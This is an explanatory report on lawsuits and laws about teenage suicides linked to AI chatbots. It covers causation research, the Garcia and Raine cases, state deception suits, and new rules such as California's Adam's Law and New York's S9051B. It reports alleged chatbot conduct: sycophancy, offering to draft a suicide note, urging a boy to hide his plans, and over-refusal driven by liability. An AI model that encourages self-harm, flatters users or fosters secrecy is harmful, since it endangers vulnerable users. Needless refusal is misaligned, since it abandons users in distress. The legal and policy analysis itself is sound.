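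Studying suicides that have already happened is much more efficient than following teenagers and waiting for deaths. If researchers knew exactly what share of all teenagers use chatbots daily, they would need the chat histories of only about 1,100 teenagers who died by suicide to detect a 20% increase in risk. With 100 deaths, closer to the usual size of such studies, they could detect only an increase of about 80% or more. In practice they would need more deaths, because nobody knows the share exactly. Pew's estimate of 28% could be off by two or three percentage points, and a 20% increase in risk would raise the share of daily users among those who died by less than four points.

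The choice of comparison group matters more than the numbers. Comparing teenagers who died by suicide with average teenagers would mostly show that those who died were more troubled. A more useful comparison would be with teenagers who also told a chatbot they were suicidal but survived. If harmful replies were much more common in the logs of those who died, it would be hard to attribute the difference to depression alone, though the most desperate users may also push hardest for such replies.

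The method assumes that families take part for reasons unrelated to what the logs contain. That is unlikely while lawsuits are under way, because parents who have found something terrible may be more eager to share the logs, or may have a lawyer who advises against it. Researchers would also need access to the accounts, and some teenagers delete their chats.

### Linking health records to use

Only a study that links companies' usage records to hospital and death records could come close to 13 million participants. It would cover people who never answer surveys or speak to journalists. It could also show whether a child became a heavy user before or after first visiting a psychiatrist.

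A large sample would not remove confounding, since health records miss everyone who never sought help and contain little about life at home or school. The method also assumes that accounts match people one to one, but siblings share tablets, and a single teenager may use ChatGPT, Snapchat's chatbot and Character.AI on the same evening. Several companies would have to take part, or the non-users of one product would include heavy users of another.

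Privacy is the biggest obstacle. Even if an independent body matched the records and gave researchers only anonymous results, somebody would still have to connect named children to evidence of their suicidal thoughts, and a leak could seriously harm those children. For many questions, researchers would need only the time of use and any safety warnings, not the text of the conversations.

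## How do courts decide who is responsible?

No US court has yet found that a chatbot caused a child's death. Several families have sued and some have settled, but a complaint is only an allegation, and a settlement ends a case before a court decides what caused the injury. So far, judges have mostly ruled on which claims may go ahead.

A family that sues an AI company in the United States usually tries to show that the chatbot is a product, that its design was defective or its warning inadequate, and that this caused the injury. Free speech law, or the immunity that websites have for what other people post, may also bar the claim. The family has to persuade a jury only that its account of the facts is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

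### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable for an injury even if it took reasonable care. A company that provides a service is normally liable only if it was negligent, so AI companies have good reason to describe their chatbots as services.

The best-known ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit that Sewell Setzer's mother brought in Florida against the developer of Character.AI, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on the companies' requests to dismiss it. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Garcia (2025) gave the Senate the full ruling in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*.

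Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. One court, for example, held that a video game was not a product for the purposes of a mother's claim that it had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product in a case about whether it had distracted a driver. Judge Conway similarly held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages or its characters' human mannerisms, rather than from the ideas expressed in it.

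In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critique of the ruling, law professor Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That is a fair objection to claims about sycophancy, since flattery is both a design choice and part of what the chatbot writes. It is less convincing for a missing age check, which the family can describe without quoting any messages. But they would still have to explain how the missing check led to the death, and that explanation would probably depend on what the chatbot wrote.

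### Defects and warnings

California courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, the jury decides whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it decides whether the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. Once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the second test requires the company to show that the benefits outweighed the risks.

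The first test looks easier for the Raine family, since few parents would expect a homework tool to offer to draft a suicide note. The outcome of the second is harder to predict. TIME reports that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to end conversations about self-harm, but also not to encourage self-harm. A jury would have to weigh the teenagers whom the new rule endangered against those whom a refusal would have left to cope alone, and nobody has reliable figures for either group.

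A plaintiff who sues over inadequate warnings must separately prove that they caused the injury. In Florida, the claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the warning that came with the product or already knew of the danger. Garcia said that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the risks, and Judge Conway accepted this as enough for the claim to proceed. Goldman asks whether a parent who never used the app would have seen a warning in it. A company could warn parents directly, but only if it knew that the user was a child.

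### What counts as a cause

A "but-for" cause is something without which the injury would not have happened. Most injuries have many such causes. If a boy would have survived without his depression, and would also have survived without the chatbot, the depression and the chatbot are both but-for causes of his death.

California juries usually ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning it contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. It does not have to be the only cause. This test and the but-for test nearly always lead to the same result, because something that made no difference is not normally a substantial factor. They differ when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm. For example, if two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, both are substantial factors even though neither is a but-for cause.

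Proximate cause limits how far responsibility extends. The harm has to be closely enough connected to the wrong, and courts often ask whether it was foreseeable. Suppose a careless driver makes a passenger miss a train, and lightning then strikes the passenger on the platform. The driver's carelessness is a but-for cause of the injury, but not a proximate cause.

Under these rules, earlier illness is not a complete defence. A defendant is generally liable for worsening a vulnerable person's condition, even if someone healthier would have been unharmed. The illness still matters because it makes the argument that the person would have died anyway more believable.

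### When the injury is a suicide

US courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, so a person who had earlier wronged the deceased was not liable for the death. But a hospital or jail may have a duty to prevent the suicide of someone in its custody, and a defendant may be liable if the wrong caused a mental illness or an impulse that the person could not control. Some courts now simply ask whether the suicide was a foreseeable result of the wrong.

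Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of her son, but Conway let the negligence claim proceed on a different basis. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce that risk if they can control it. Conway found that the complaint adequately alleged that releasing Character.AI created such a risk. Her ruling settled that the companies could have owed Sewell a duty, but not whether they had caused his death.

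Older California cases could help either side in the suits against OpenAI. In 1988 the state's supreme court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot should have no greater duty than a pastor. The families could reply that the pastors were not selling a mass-market product, and that their complaint is about what ChatGPT did as well as what it failed to do.

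Courts have also held people responsible for words alone. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide. If a person's words can be a legal cause of a suicide, a chatbot's words probably can be too, although Carter's intentions were central to her case and a chatbot has none.

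### From a statistic to one death

Studies of large groups can enter an individual case through a measure called relative risk, or RR. This is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who were not. Under strict assumptions, the probability that the exposure caused a particular exposed person's injury is

(RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose that 100 of every million unexposed people die, and 150 of every million exposed people. The relative risk (RR) is 1.5. Of the 150 deaths among the exposed, 100 would have happened anyway and 50 are extra, so the chance that any one of them is an extra death is 50 in 150, or 33%.

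| RR | Deaths per million exposed people, if 100 would have died anyway | Extra deaths | Probability that the exposure caused a given death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

A plaintiff has to show that an exposure more likely than not caused the harm, so some courts have looked for a relative risk above 2, meaning that the harm is more than twice as common among exposed people as among unexposed people. The Texas Supreme Court did so in 1997, in a case about a drug for morning sickness. Other courts treat the figure as one piece of evidence among several.

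The formula assumes that the study measured a causal effect without confounding and that the person in the case was typical of the study's participants. It also assumes that the exposure never prevented an injury or merely hastened one that would have happened anyway. For example, if a chatbot hastened some suicides by a few months within the same year, it would have affected each of them without changing the annual total.

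Prevented deaths can distort the answer even more. In the previous section's invented example, 65 in a million young people would have died without the chatbot. The chatbot prevented 30 of those deaths and caused 30 others, so the total stayed at 65 and the RR is 1. The formula therefore gives a probability of zero, even though the chatbot caused 30 of the 65 deaths that occurred, or 46%.

A strict threshold also produces odd results. At a relative risk of 1.9, the exposure would have caused about 47% of the deaths, but no family could win on statistics alone. At 2.1, every family could win, including the 48% whose child would have died anyway.

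For chatbots and suicide, all this is still hypothetical, because no reliable estimate of the relative risk exists. Even a good estimate for daily use might be of little use in a particular case. If daily use raised the risk by 20%, the formula would give a 17% probability of causation, but the families who sue mostly complain about specific replies to a suicidal child, not about daily use, and the risk from those replies could be much higher. For now, their lawyers have to rely on the chat logs, experts who interpret them, and evidence about the rest of the child's life. The company's experts can offer the jury a different reading of the same material.

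### Free speech

The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims, because users have a right to receive Character.AI's output. Judge Conway accepted that the defendants could rely on their users' rights, as a beer seller had relied on the rights of its young male customers in an earlier case. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, speech has to express something, and the companies had compared chatbots with video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive.

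Goldman replies that stringing words together is the definition of speech. FIRE, a US free speech group, supported an immediate appeal, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that the order was "unduly narrow and dismissive". The critics are probably right on this narrow point, because it would be strange if a government could freely ban a chatbot's explanation of the government's policies just because no human had written the sentences.

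But treating the output as speech would not necessarily end a lawsuit. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, and it did not prevent Carter's conviction. A court would still have to decide whether a given reply falls within an exception, and whether a claim about an app's design restricts speech at all. CHILD USA, a child protection group, overstates the ruling when it reads it as reflecting an understanding that the issue is how a chatbot was designed, not what it said, because the judge left the question open.

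### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields companies from liability for what others post on their platforms, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). As a result, people who are defamed on a social network usually have to sue the author. The immunity does not clearly cover a chatbot's replies, because the company's own model writes them. A company can argue that the user's messages shaped the answer. That argument is stronger for a Character.AI persona that another user wrote than for an ordinary ChatGPT reply.

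Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The *Garcia* ruling does not support this, because Conway decided the questions about speech and products without ruling on Section 230. OpenAI has raised the defence against the Raines.

### How the Garcia case ended

Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell and not at Garcia. Conway also dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, but allowed the rest to proceed, including claims that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and knowingly helped its developer.

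The case settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether Character.AI caused Sewell's death and before any appeals court had ruled on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, but lawyers will keep citing it because there are so few others.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and also claims wrongful death and unfair business practices. The family also accuses OpenAI of deliberately relaxing its safeguards. TIME reports that their lawyers will therefore have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. A claim of defective design under strict liability doesn't require this proof, but proving it could greatly increase the damages.

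OpenAI mainly disputes specific causation, arguing that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that the company also told the court he was taking a medication that could make such thoughts worse. If the jury believes this, it may conclude that he would have died anyway. But the same history could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, since the company itself says he had told ChatGPT about it.

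In a filing quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI also blames "improper use" of ChatGPT. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that the company's terms require under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

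The argument about terms looks weak on its own. Minors can cancel most contracts they make, and in California, misuse that the maker could have foreseen may reduce the damages but does not usually defeat the claim. OpenAI had written rules for conversations about self-harm by 2022, according to TIME, so it would struggle to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable. The argument that Adam deliberately got around a safeguard is better. A jury might assign him part of the responsibility, but it would have to decide how much a suicidal 16-year-old can bear.

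### The coordinated cases in California

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding, JCCP 5431. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court order of 3 February, coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI from several California counties. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, perhaps because theirs was the oldest case and they had the most to lose from waiting for the others. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to manage them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing plaintiffs, helped file four more suits on 14 October and expects them to join the proceeding.

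Coordination lets one judge settle disputes that the cases share, such as which documents OpenAI must hand over, but each plaintiff still has to prove what caused his or her own injury. Most of the cases do not concern children. Of the eight cases in the original request for coordination, five were over deaths, and only two of those who died were minors, Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

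The plaintiffs' lawyers nevertheless blame the injuries on a common set of design features: ChatGPT's persistent memory, human mannerisms, sycophancy and availability at all hours. Four of the eight cases also rely on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence. The law the lawyers cite is California's criminal law on aiding suicide.

Related claims can still proceed elsewhere. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to halt a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case concerns whether it contributed to his suicide, so jurors could find that it contributed to one death but not the other.

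KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No jury has decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the 83-page complaint calls ChatGPT a dangerous product, alleges that it contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The case moved to federal court, but in September a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling did not decide whether Florida's claims are valid.

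Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. For example, the states object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app. Several also accuse it of unlawfully collecting children's data. A mother and her two children made the same accusation in a proposed class action they filed on 13 October.

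A claim of deception can succeed without proof that ChatGPT caused any particular child's death. The state has to show that the company told the public something misleading about safety, and the law can penalise the statement itself. If a company tells parents that its chatbot reliably directs suicidal teenagers to help, when its own tests show that it often fails to, the statement is misleading whether or not a child has died. Tests with fake teenage accounts are weak evidence of injury, but they are much better evidence of deception because they show how the product behaves.

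Private plaintiffs have less of this advantage. When Garcia sued under Florida's deceptive practices law, she had to allege a deceptive act, causation and actual damages. Conway let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real.

The states' case still raises some questions of cause. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, the states want damages and court orders as well as penalties, and they allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. The more compensation they seek for harm, the more evidence of harm they will need. If they won on deception alone, parents would learn little about what ChatGPT does to children.

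OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Even if both points are true, they may not refute the charge of deception, which depends on what the company said about those protections and what it knew at the time.

### What the social media cases show

The cases against social media companies are a few years ahead of those against AI companies. In November 2025 a Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, allowed the first of thousands of claims to go to juries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025). Two verdicts in March 2026 illustrate the two legal routes. A Los Angeles jury had to consider what had caused one young woman's problems before it found Meta and Google liable for harm to her. The state of New Mexico won $375 million because Meta had misled the public, and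 it did not have to prove what had caused any individual child's illness.

Neither verdict settled the scientific debate about social media and mental health. The Los Angeles jury decided what was more likely than not for one person, based on the evidence that two sets of lawyers chose to present, and the next plaintiff might lose. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that Meta's attorney opposed a lawyer's request to combine the second and third Los Angeles trials, calling them "fundamentally different cases".

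A group of states also sued Meta in federal court, accusing it of designing its products to be addictive. According to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, the judge refused to dismiss the case and planned a trial for August 2026 with an advisory jury, whose verdict would not have bound her. Meta settled with state attorneys general that month. As with Character.AI, the settlement is evidence that the company preferred paying or changing its products to risking a loss at trial, not that its products caused the harm.

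AI companies have a harder time using Section 230 as a defense than Meta does, because their own systems write the words that families complain about. A jury can also read those words in the chat logs. But plaintiffs' experts have less research to draw on against AI companies than they had in the social media cases, because researchers have studied social media for much longer.

### Do lawsuits make chatbots safer?

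Lawsuits can change a company's behaviour long before a verdict. Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, an essay on AI policy, argues that lawsuits over teenage suicides prompted OpenAI to introduce age detection, parental controls and content limits for minors. The threat of damages, legal costs and the release of embarrassing documents gives a company a reason to act even if the science is unsettled.

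Lawsuits may be only part of the reason OpenAI introduced parental controls. The company announced them in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, but by then 44 state attorneys general had also warned the industry and the Senate had heard from the parents. CHILD USA objects that the controls are optional for families and rely on imperfect detection. A company that wants to limit its liability may also choose measures that look good in court, whether or not they protect many children.

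Liability also pushes companies towards some kinds of safety more than others. A family can sue over a dangerous reply that appears in a log, but hardly anyone sues because a chatbot refused to talk to a frightened teenager who then told nobody. A company that thinks only about lawsuits may therefore make its chatbot too quick to refuse. Goldman worries that holding Google liable as a supplier could discourage companies from letting others build on their models.

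Hyperdimensional concedes that some companies will ignore the threat of lawsuits, and sees this as a reason for a simple law that requires basic safeguards of everyone. The threat is probably weakest for small developers with little money and for developers based abroad, while a large company like OpenAI has far more to lose.

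## What do new and proposed laws require?

Legislators can require safeguards without proving what caused any particular child's death, and in 2026 many did. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse counts 12 states with chatbot laws by July. JCOTS counted 16, probably because the two counts included different kinds of law. California and New York both passed chatbot laws in 2025 and have since added much stricter ones.

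Many of the state proposals copy California's first law, SB 243. They typically require a notice that the chatbot is not human and a plan for users in crisis, forbid chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, and exempt customer service bots. The newer laws also regulate how a chatbot behaves towards a child.

Four measures show the range:

- **SB 243** is the California law of October 2025, printed in full in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).
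- **Adam's Law** is California's SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text.
- **S9051B** is a New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. Its text is in New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026).
- **The GUARD Act** is a federal bill. The version described here is the one that a Senate committee sent to the full chamber in May 2026, as published by the U.S. Congress.

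| | SB 243 | Adam's Law | S9051B | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Mostly July 2027 | January 2027 | 180 days after enactment |
| Minors' access | Allowed | Allowed, with limits | Allowed, without 12 features | Banned from AI companions |
| Age | Extra duties only if the company knows the user is a minor | Use an age signal, or protect everyone as a child | Check age, or remove the features | Identity document or similar check |
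| Time | Reminder every three hours | One hour a session, two hours a day, unless a parent changes it | No limit | No limit |
| Outside scrutiny | Yearly report on crisis referrals from July 2027 | Independent audits from 2029 | None required | None required |
| Who can sue | Injured users | Public prosecutors, and harmed children for some violations | State attorney general | US attorney general, and states for court orders |
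| Amount | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $250,000 per violation |

### Which chatbots count

Both California laws cover "companion chatbots", which they define by what a product can do, not by how a company markets it. The term covers chatbots that give human-like answers and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations, so it probably includes ChatGPT. JCOTS warns that the exemptions might exclude mainstream chatbots, but the exemption for business and productivity tools applies only to bots used solely for those purposes.

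New York's definition is even wider, covering any generative AI system that answers in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Customer service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't discuss other topics.

The GUARD Act would require chatbots to display notices and would ban minors from using AI companions. A chatbot is an AI companion if it simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction, and either shows persistent affection, responds to emotional disclosures, or presents itself as a character or social being. It is unclear whether a homework assistant would count as a companion if a pupil confides in it. Depending on the answer, the bill would ban teenagers from a few specialised apps or from most of the chatbots they use.

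### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Telling users that they are talking to an AI is the most common duty and the easiest to meet. SB 243 requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires a reminder every three hours, for users known to be minors, that the chatbot is artificial and that they should take a break. The GUARD Act would require a notice at the start of every conversation. The committee dropped an earlier draft's requirement to repeat the notice every 30 minutes.

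Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors and replaces them with broader ones, including repeated notices in language suited to a child. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, and the repeal specifies no later date, but the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. As written, neither law will require companies to give minors the three-hour reminder during the first half of 2027. SB 243's duty to keep known minors from sexually explicit images also lapses for those six months, although the criminal law on such images still applies. SB 243's rules for users of all ages, including its crisis protocol, stay in force throughout.

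### Crisis protocols

New York was the first state to require a protocol for suicidal users. Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) dates that law to May 2025. SB 243, which followed in October, forbids companies to operate a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish its details.

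Adam's Law also requires a company to act if it determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm. The company must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line, or do both. It may not notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, an exception that matters for children whose parents abuse them.

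When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company can choose the crisis line instead of alerting parents. It must tell a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or seriously injured themselves because of the conversations. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, overstated the law when it reported that companies "will be required to alert parents" when a chatbot detects such a threat.

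The company must then keep any conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. The same applies after it has warned a parent about an emergency. Families and researchers have struggled to obtain complete logs, so this could be one of the law's most useful rules.

### Banning products or features

California's legislature first passed AB 1064, in 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the bill would have kept from minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. This was close to a ban, because a company can hardly show that a language model is incapable of a dangerous reply, even if it makes such replies rarer. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he thought it might lead to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots.

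Adam's Law covers much of the same behaviour but requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent it. These measures are meant to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, praising the child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from taking breaks or talking to a suitable adult. The chatbot also may not try to diagnose or treat a child's health problems unless it is a regulated medical device. OpenAI supported the law.

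New York's S9051B bans 12 "unsafe" features outright. A chatbot has one if its design leads it, at any point in a conversation, to do any of the following:

1. suggest that it is a human being or human character, is alive or has human emotions;
2. imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
3. present something as its personal opinion, or make an emotional appeal;
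4. flatter the user or engage in sycophancy;
5. ask about the user's emotions unprompted;
6. use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session;
7. deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings;
8. simulate companionship in some other way that the attorney general has listed in regulations;
9. endorse or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
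10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help;
11. put engagement ahead of its safeguards;
12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

Several of these features match behaviour in the best-known cases. A chatbot that played Daenerys for a 14-year-old would have the first two, and one that urged a boy to hide his plans from his family would have the tenth. But the list could also cover harmless uses, such as a chatbot that speaks as Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson, or a tutor that tells a pupil which of two essays it thinks is better. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

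The rule on memory could make a chatbot less safe. If a girl mentions on Monday that she has been thinking about death and asks an ambiguous question on Wednesday, her earlier message might reveal the danger. New York's limit on memory, unlike California's, has no exception for information needed for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can write regulations to enforce the law, but it is not clear that these could add an exception. However, chatbots in the tests described earlier did worse as conversations grew longer, which is a reason to limit what they carry over.

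The GUARD Act would go furthest by barring everyone under 18 from AI companions, even with a parent's consent. It would also create two crimes, each punishable by a fine of up to $250,000. The first covers companies that release a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to kill or injure themselves or commit serious violence. The second crime is narrower than New York's ban on facilitating suicide, because a chatbot that answers a question about methods might not be inducing anyone to use them.

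The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that civil liberties groups fear the bill could keep children from getting homework help. Their worry is reasonable because the bill defines a companion vaguely. The Record also says that users would have to show identification every time they talk to a companion, but the version the committee reported requires only that companies recheck ages "periodically".

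A few bans concern particular products. CalMatters reports that Newsom also signed a four-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots for children under 16.

### Age assurance

Any rule for minors depends on knowing who is a minor. SB 243 mostly avoids this problem by applying its special duties only when a company knows that a user is a minor, but this may give companies a reason not to ask users their age.

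Under Adam's Law, companies can either rely on the age signal that another California law requires devices and app stores to send to apps, or give every user the protections meant for children. When the legislature created the signal in 2025, it was based on the age someone typed in while setting up the device, so it would be wrong if that person entered a false age. Newsom signed Adam's Law and a bill revising the state's age-checking rules on the same day.

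In New York, a company may provide the 12 features only to a user whose age it has checked and whom it doesn't know to be a minor. Anyone whose age hasn't been checked therefore gets the restricted version, including adults. Companies may accept a user's claim to be a child but must check a claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that either needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the data collected for the age check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it.

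The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill set conflicting standards, because it defined a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18 but also required companies to check everyone's age. The two standards can be read together, since a company must run the check and is then protected if a 16-year-old passes as an adult without its knowledge. But the lobby group is right that any adult who wants the full product would have to go through an age check.

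The GUARD Act has the strictest age checks. Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect and restore each one only after verifying that the user is an adult. They could verify this with an identity document, or with age information from a bank, device or app store account if that information is based on an identity document. A birth date typed in by the user would not be enough.

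Laws that require age checks may face constitutional challenges. *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify age. In cases that don't involve obscenity, however, some courts have applied a much harder test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict minors' access to online platforms, and have struck them down.

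Strict scrutiny can also apply to rules that single out speech for its content. If courts treat a chatbot's output as speech, New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions look vulnerable to a challenge on those grounds. A daily time limit is easier to defend because it applies whatever the chatbot writes.

### Parental controls

Under Adam's Law, a child's account starts with push notifications off and with limits of one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Memory of earlier conversations is also off, although it can be on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if the company has effective controls to stop it from weakening the safeguards. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and a teenager whose parents never link an account keeps the strictest settings. Parents of children under 16 can also block access entirely.

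The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) summarises a bipartisan bill that works in a similar way. A minor would need a parent's verified consent to open an account, and teenagers without a linked family account would permanently have the most protective settings. The bill would also give parents tools to monitor a child's chatbot use "at scale". California's definition of parental controls includes usage limits and "transparency tools", but the law does not explicitly require that parents be able to read the conversations.

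New York's law and the GUARD Act give parents no role in deciding what a child can use.

### Risk assessments and audits

From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot in California, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The assessment must summarise the company's tests and name the public benchmarks the company consulted. A company that used only public benchmarks must explain why. This requirement is sensible because the existing suicide benchmarks now reveal so little.

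Under the law, a company must look for any reasonably foreseeable physical harm, but psychological harm counts only if it would be severe "to a reasonable child". A company might argue that it need not plan for unusually fragile children. Suicide and self-injury count regardless because they are physical harms, but developing delusions or dependence might not.

An independent auditor must then check whether the company has followed the law. Existing products need their first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. They also need an extra audit before any major change that raises the risk to children. The public sees a high-level summary. The state attorney general receives a fuller one and can demand the complete report "for cause", but must keep it confidential.

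Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. This spares small firms a large expense, but it probably also exempts most makers of specialised companion apps, which did far worse than general assistants in the comparison by Brewster and colleagues. For the first few years, auditors will therefore mainly examine general assistants.

Senator Curtis's office's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) outlines a federal bill that would require an audit every year.

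### Incident reporting

Two California rules partly fill the gap in incident reporting that JCOTS identified. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the office will publish the data. Because the count covers referrals rather than people, one distressed user could account for 50 of them. The figure also won't show how many recipients were minors or sought help. It could rise because more users are in crisis or because the company has become better at noticing them.

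Adam's Law requires a channel through which anyone can report a child safety incident to the company. The attorney general must open a separate channel for complaints by 2028, and New York's attorney general must run a similar website. None of these rules requires a company to tell the state about every serious injury as it occurs. JCOTS recommends that Virginia require adverse incidents to be reported to its health agencies.

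### Liability

SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, children can sue if they suffer actual harm because a company broke the rules on crisis response, default settings, notices or chatbot behaviour. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Only public prosecutors can enforce the requirements for risk assessments and audits, so children can't sue under Adam's Law just because a company skipped one.

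New York's attorney general enforces S9051B and, as in the states' deception suits, can seek a penalty without showing that anyone was injured. S9051B gives families no right to sue under it, but families in both states can still bring ordinary negligence and product liability claims.

A 2025 California law also stops developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). A company can still deny that its chatbot caused the injury.

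### Congress and the states

Members of Congress broadly agree that children need protection from chatbots, but not on how much. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April. The House of Representatives took a milder approach. On 29 June it passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills, by 267 votes to 117, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

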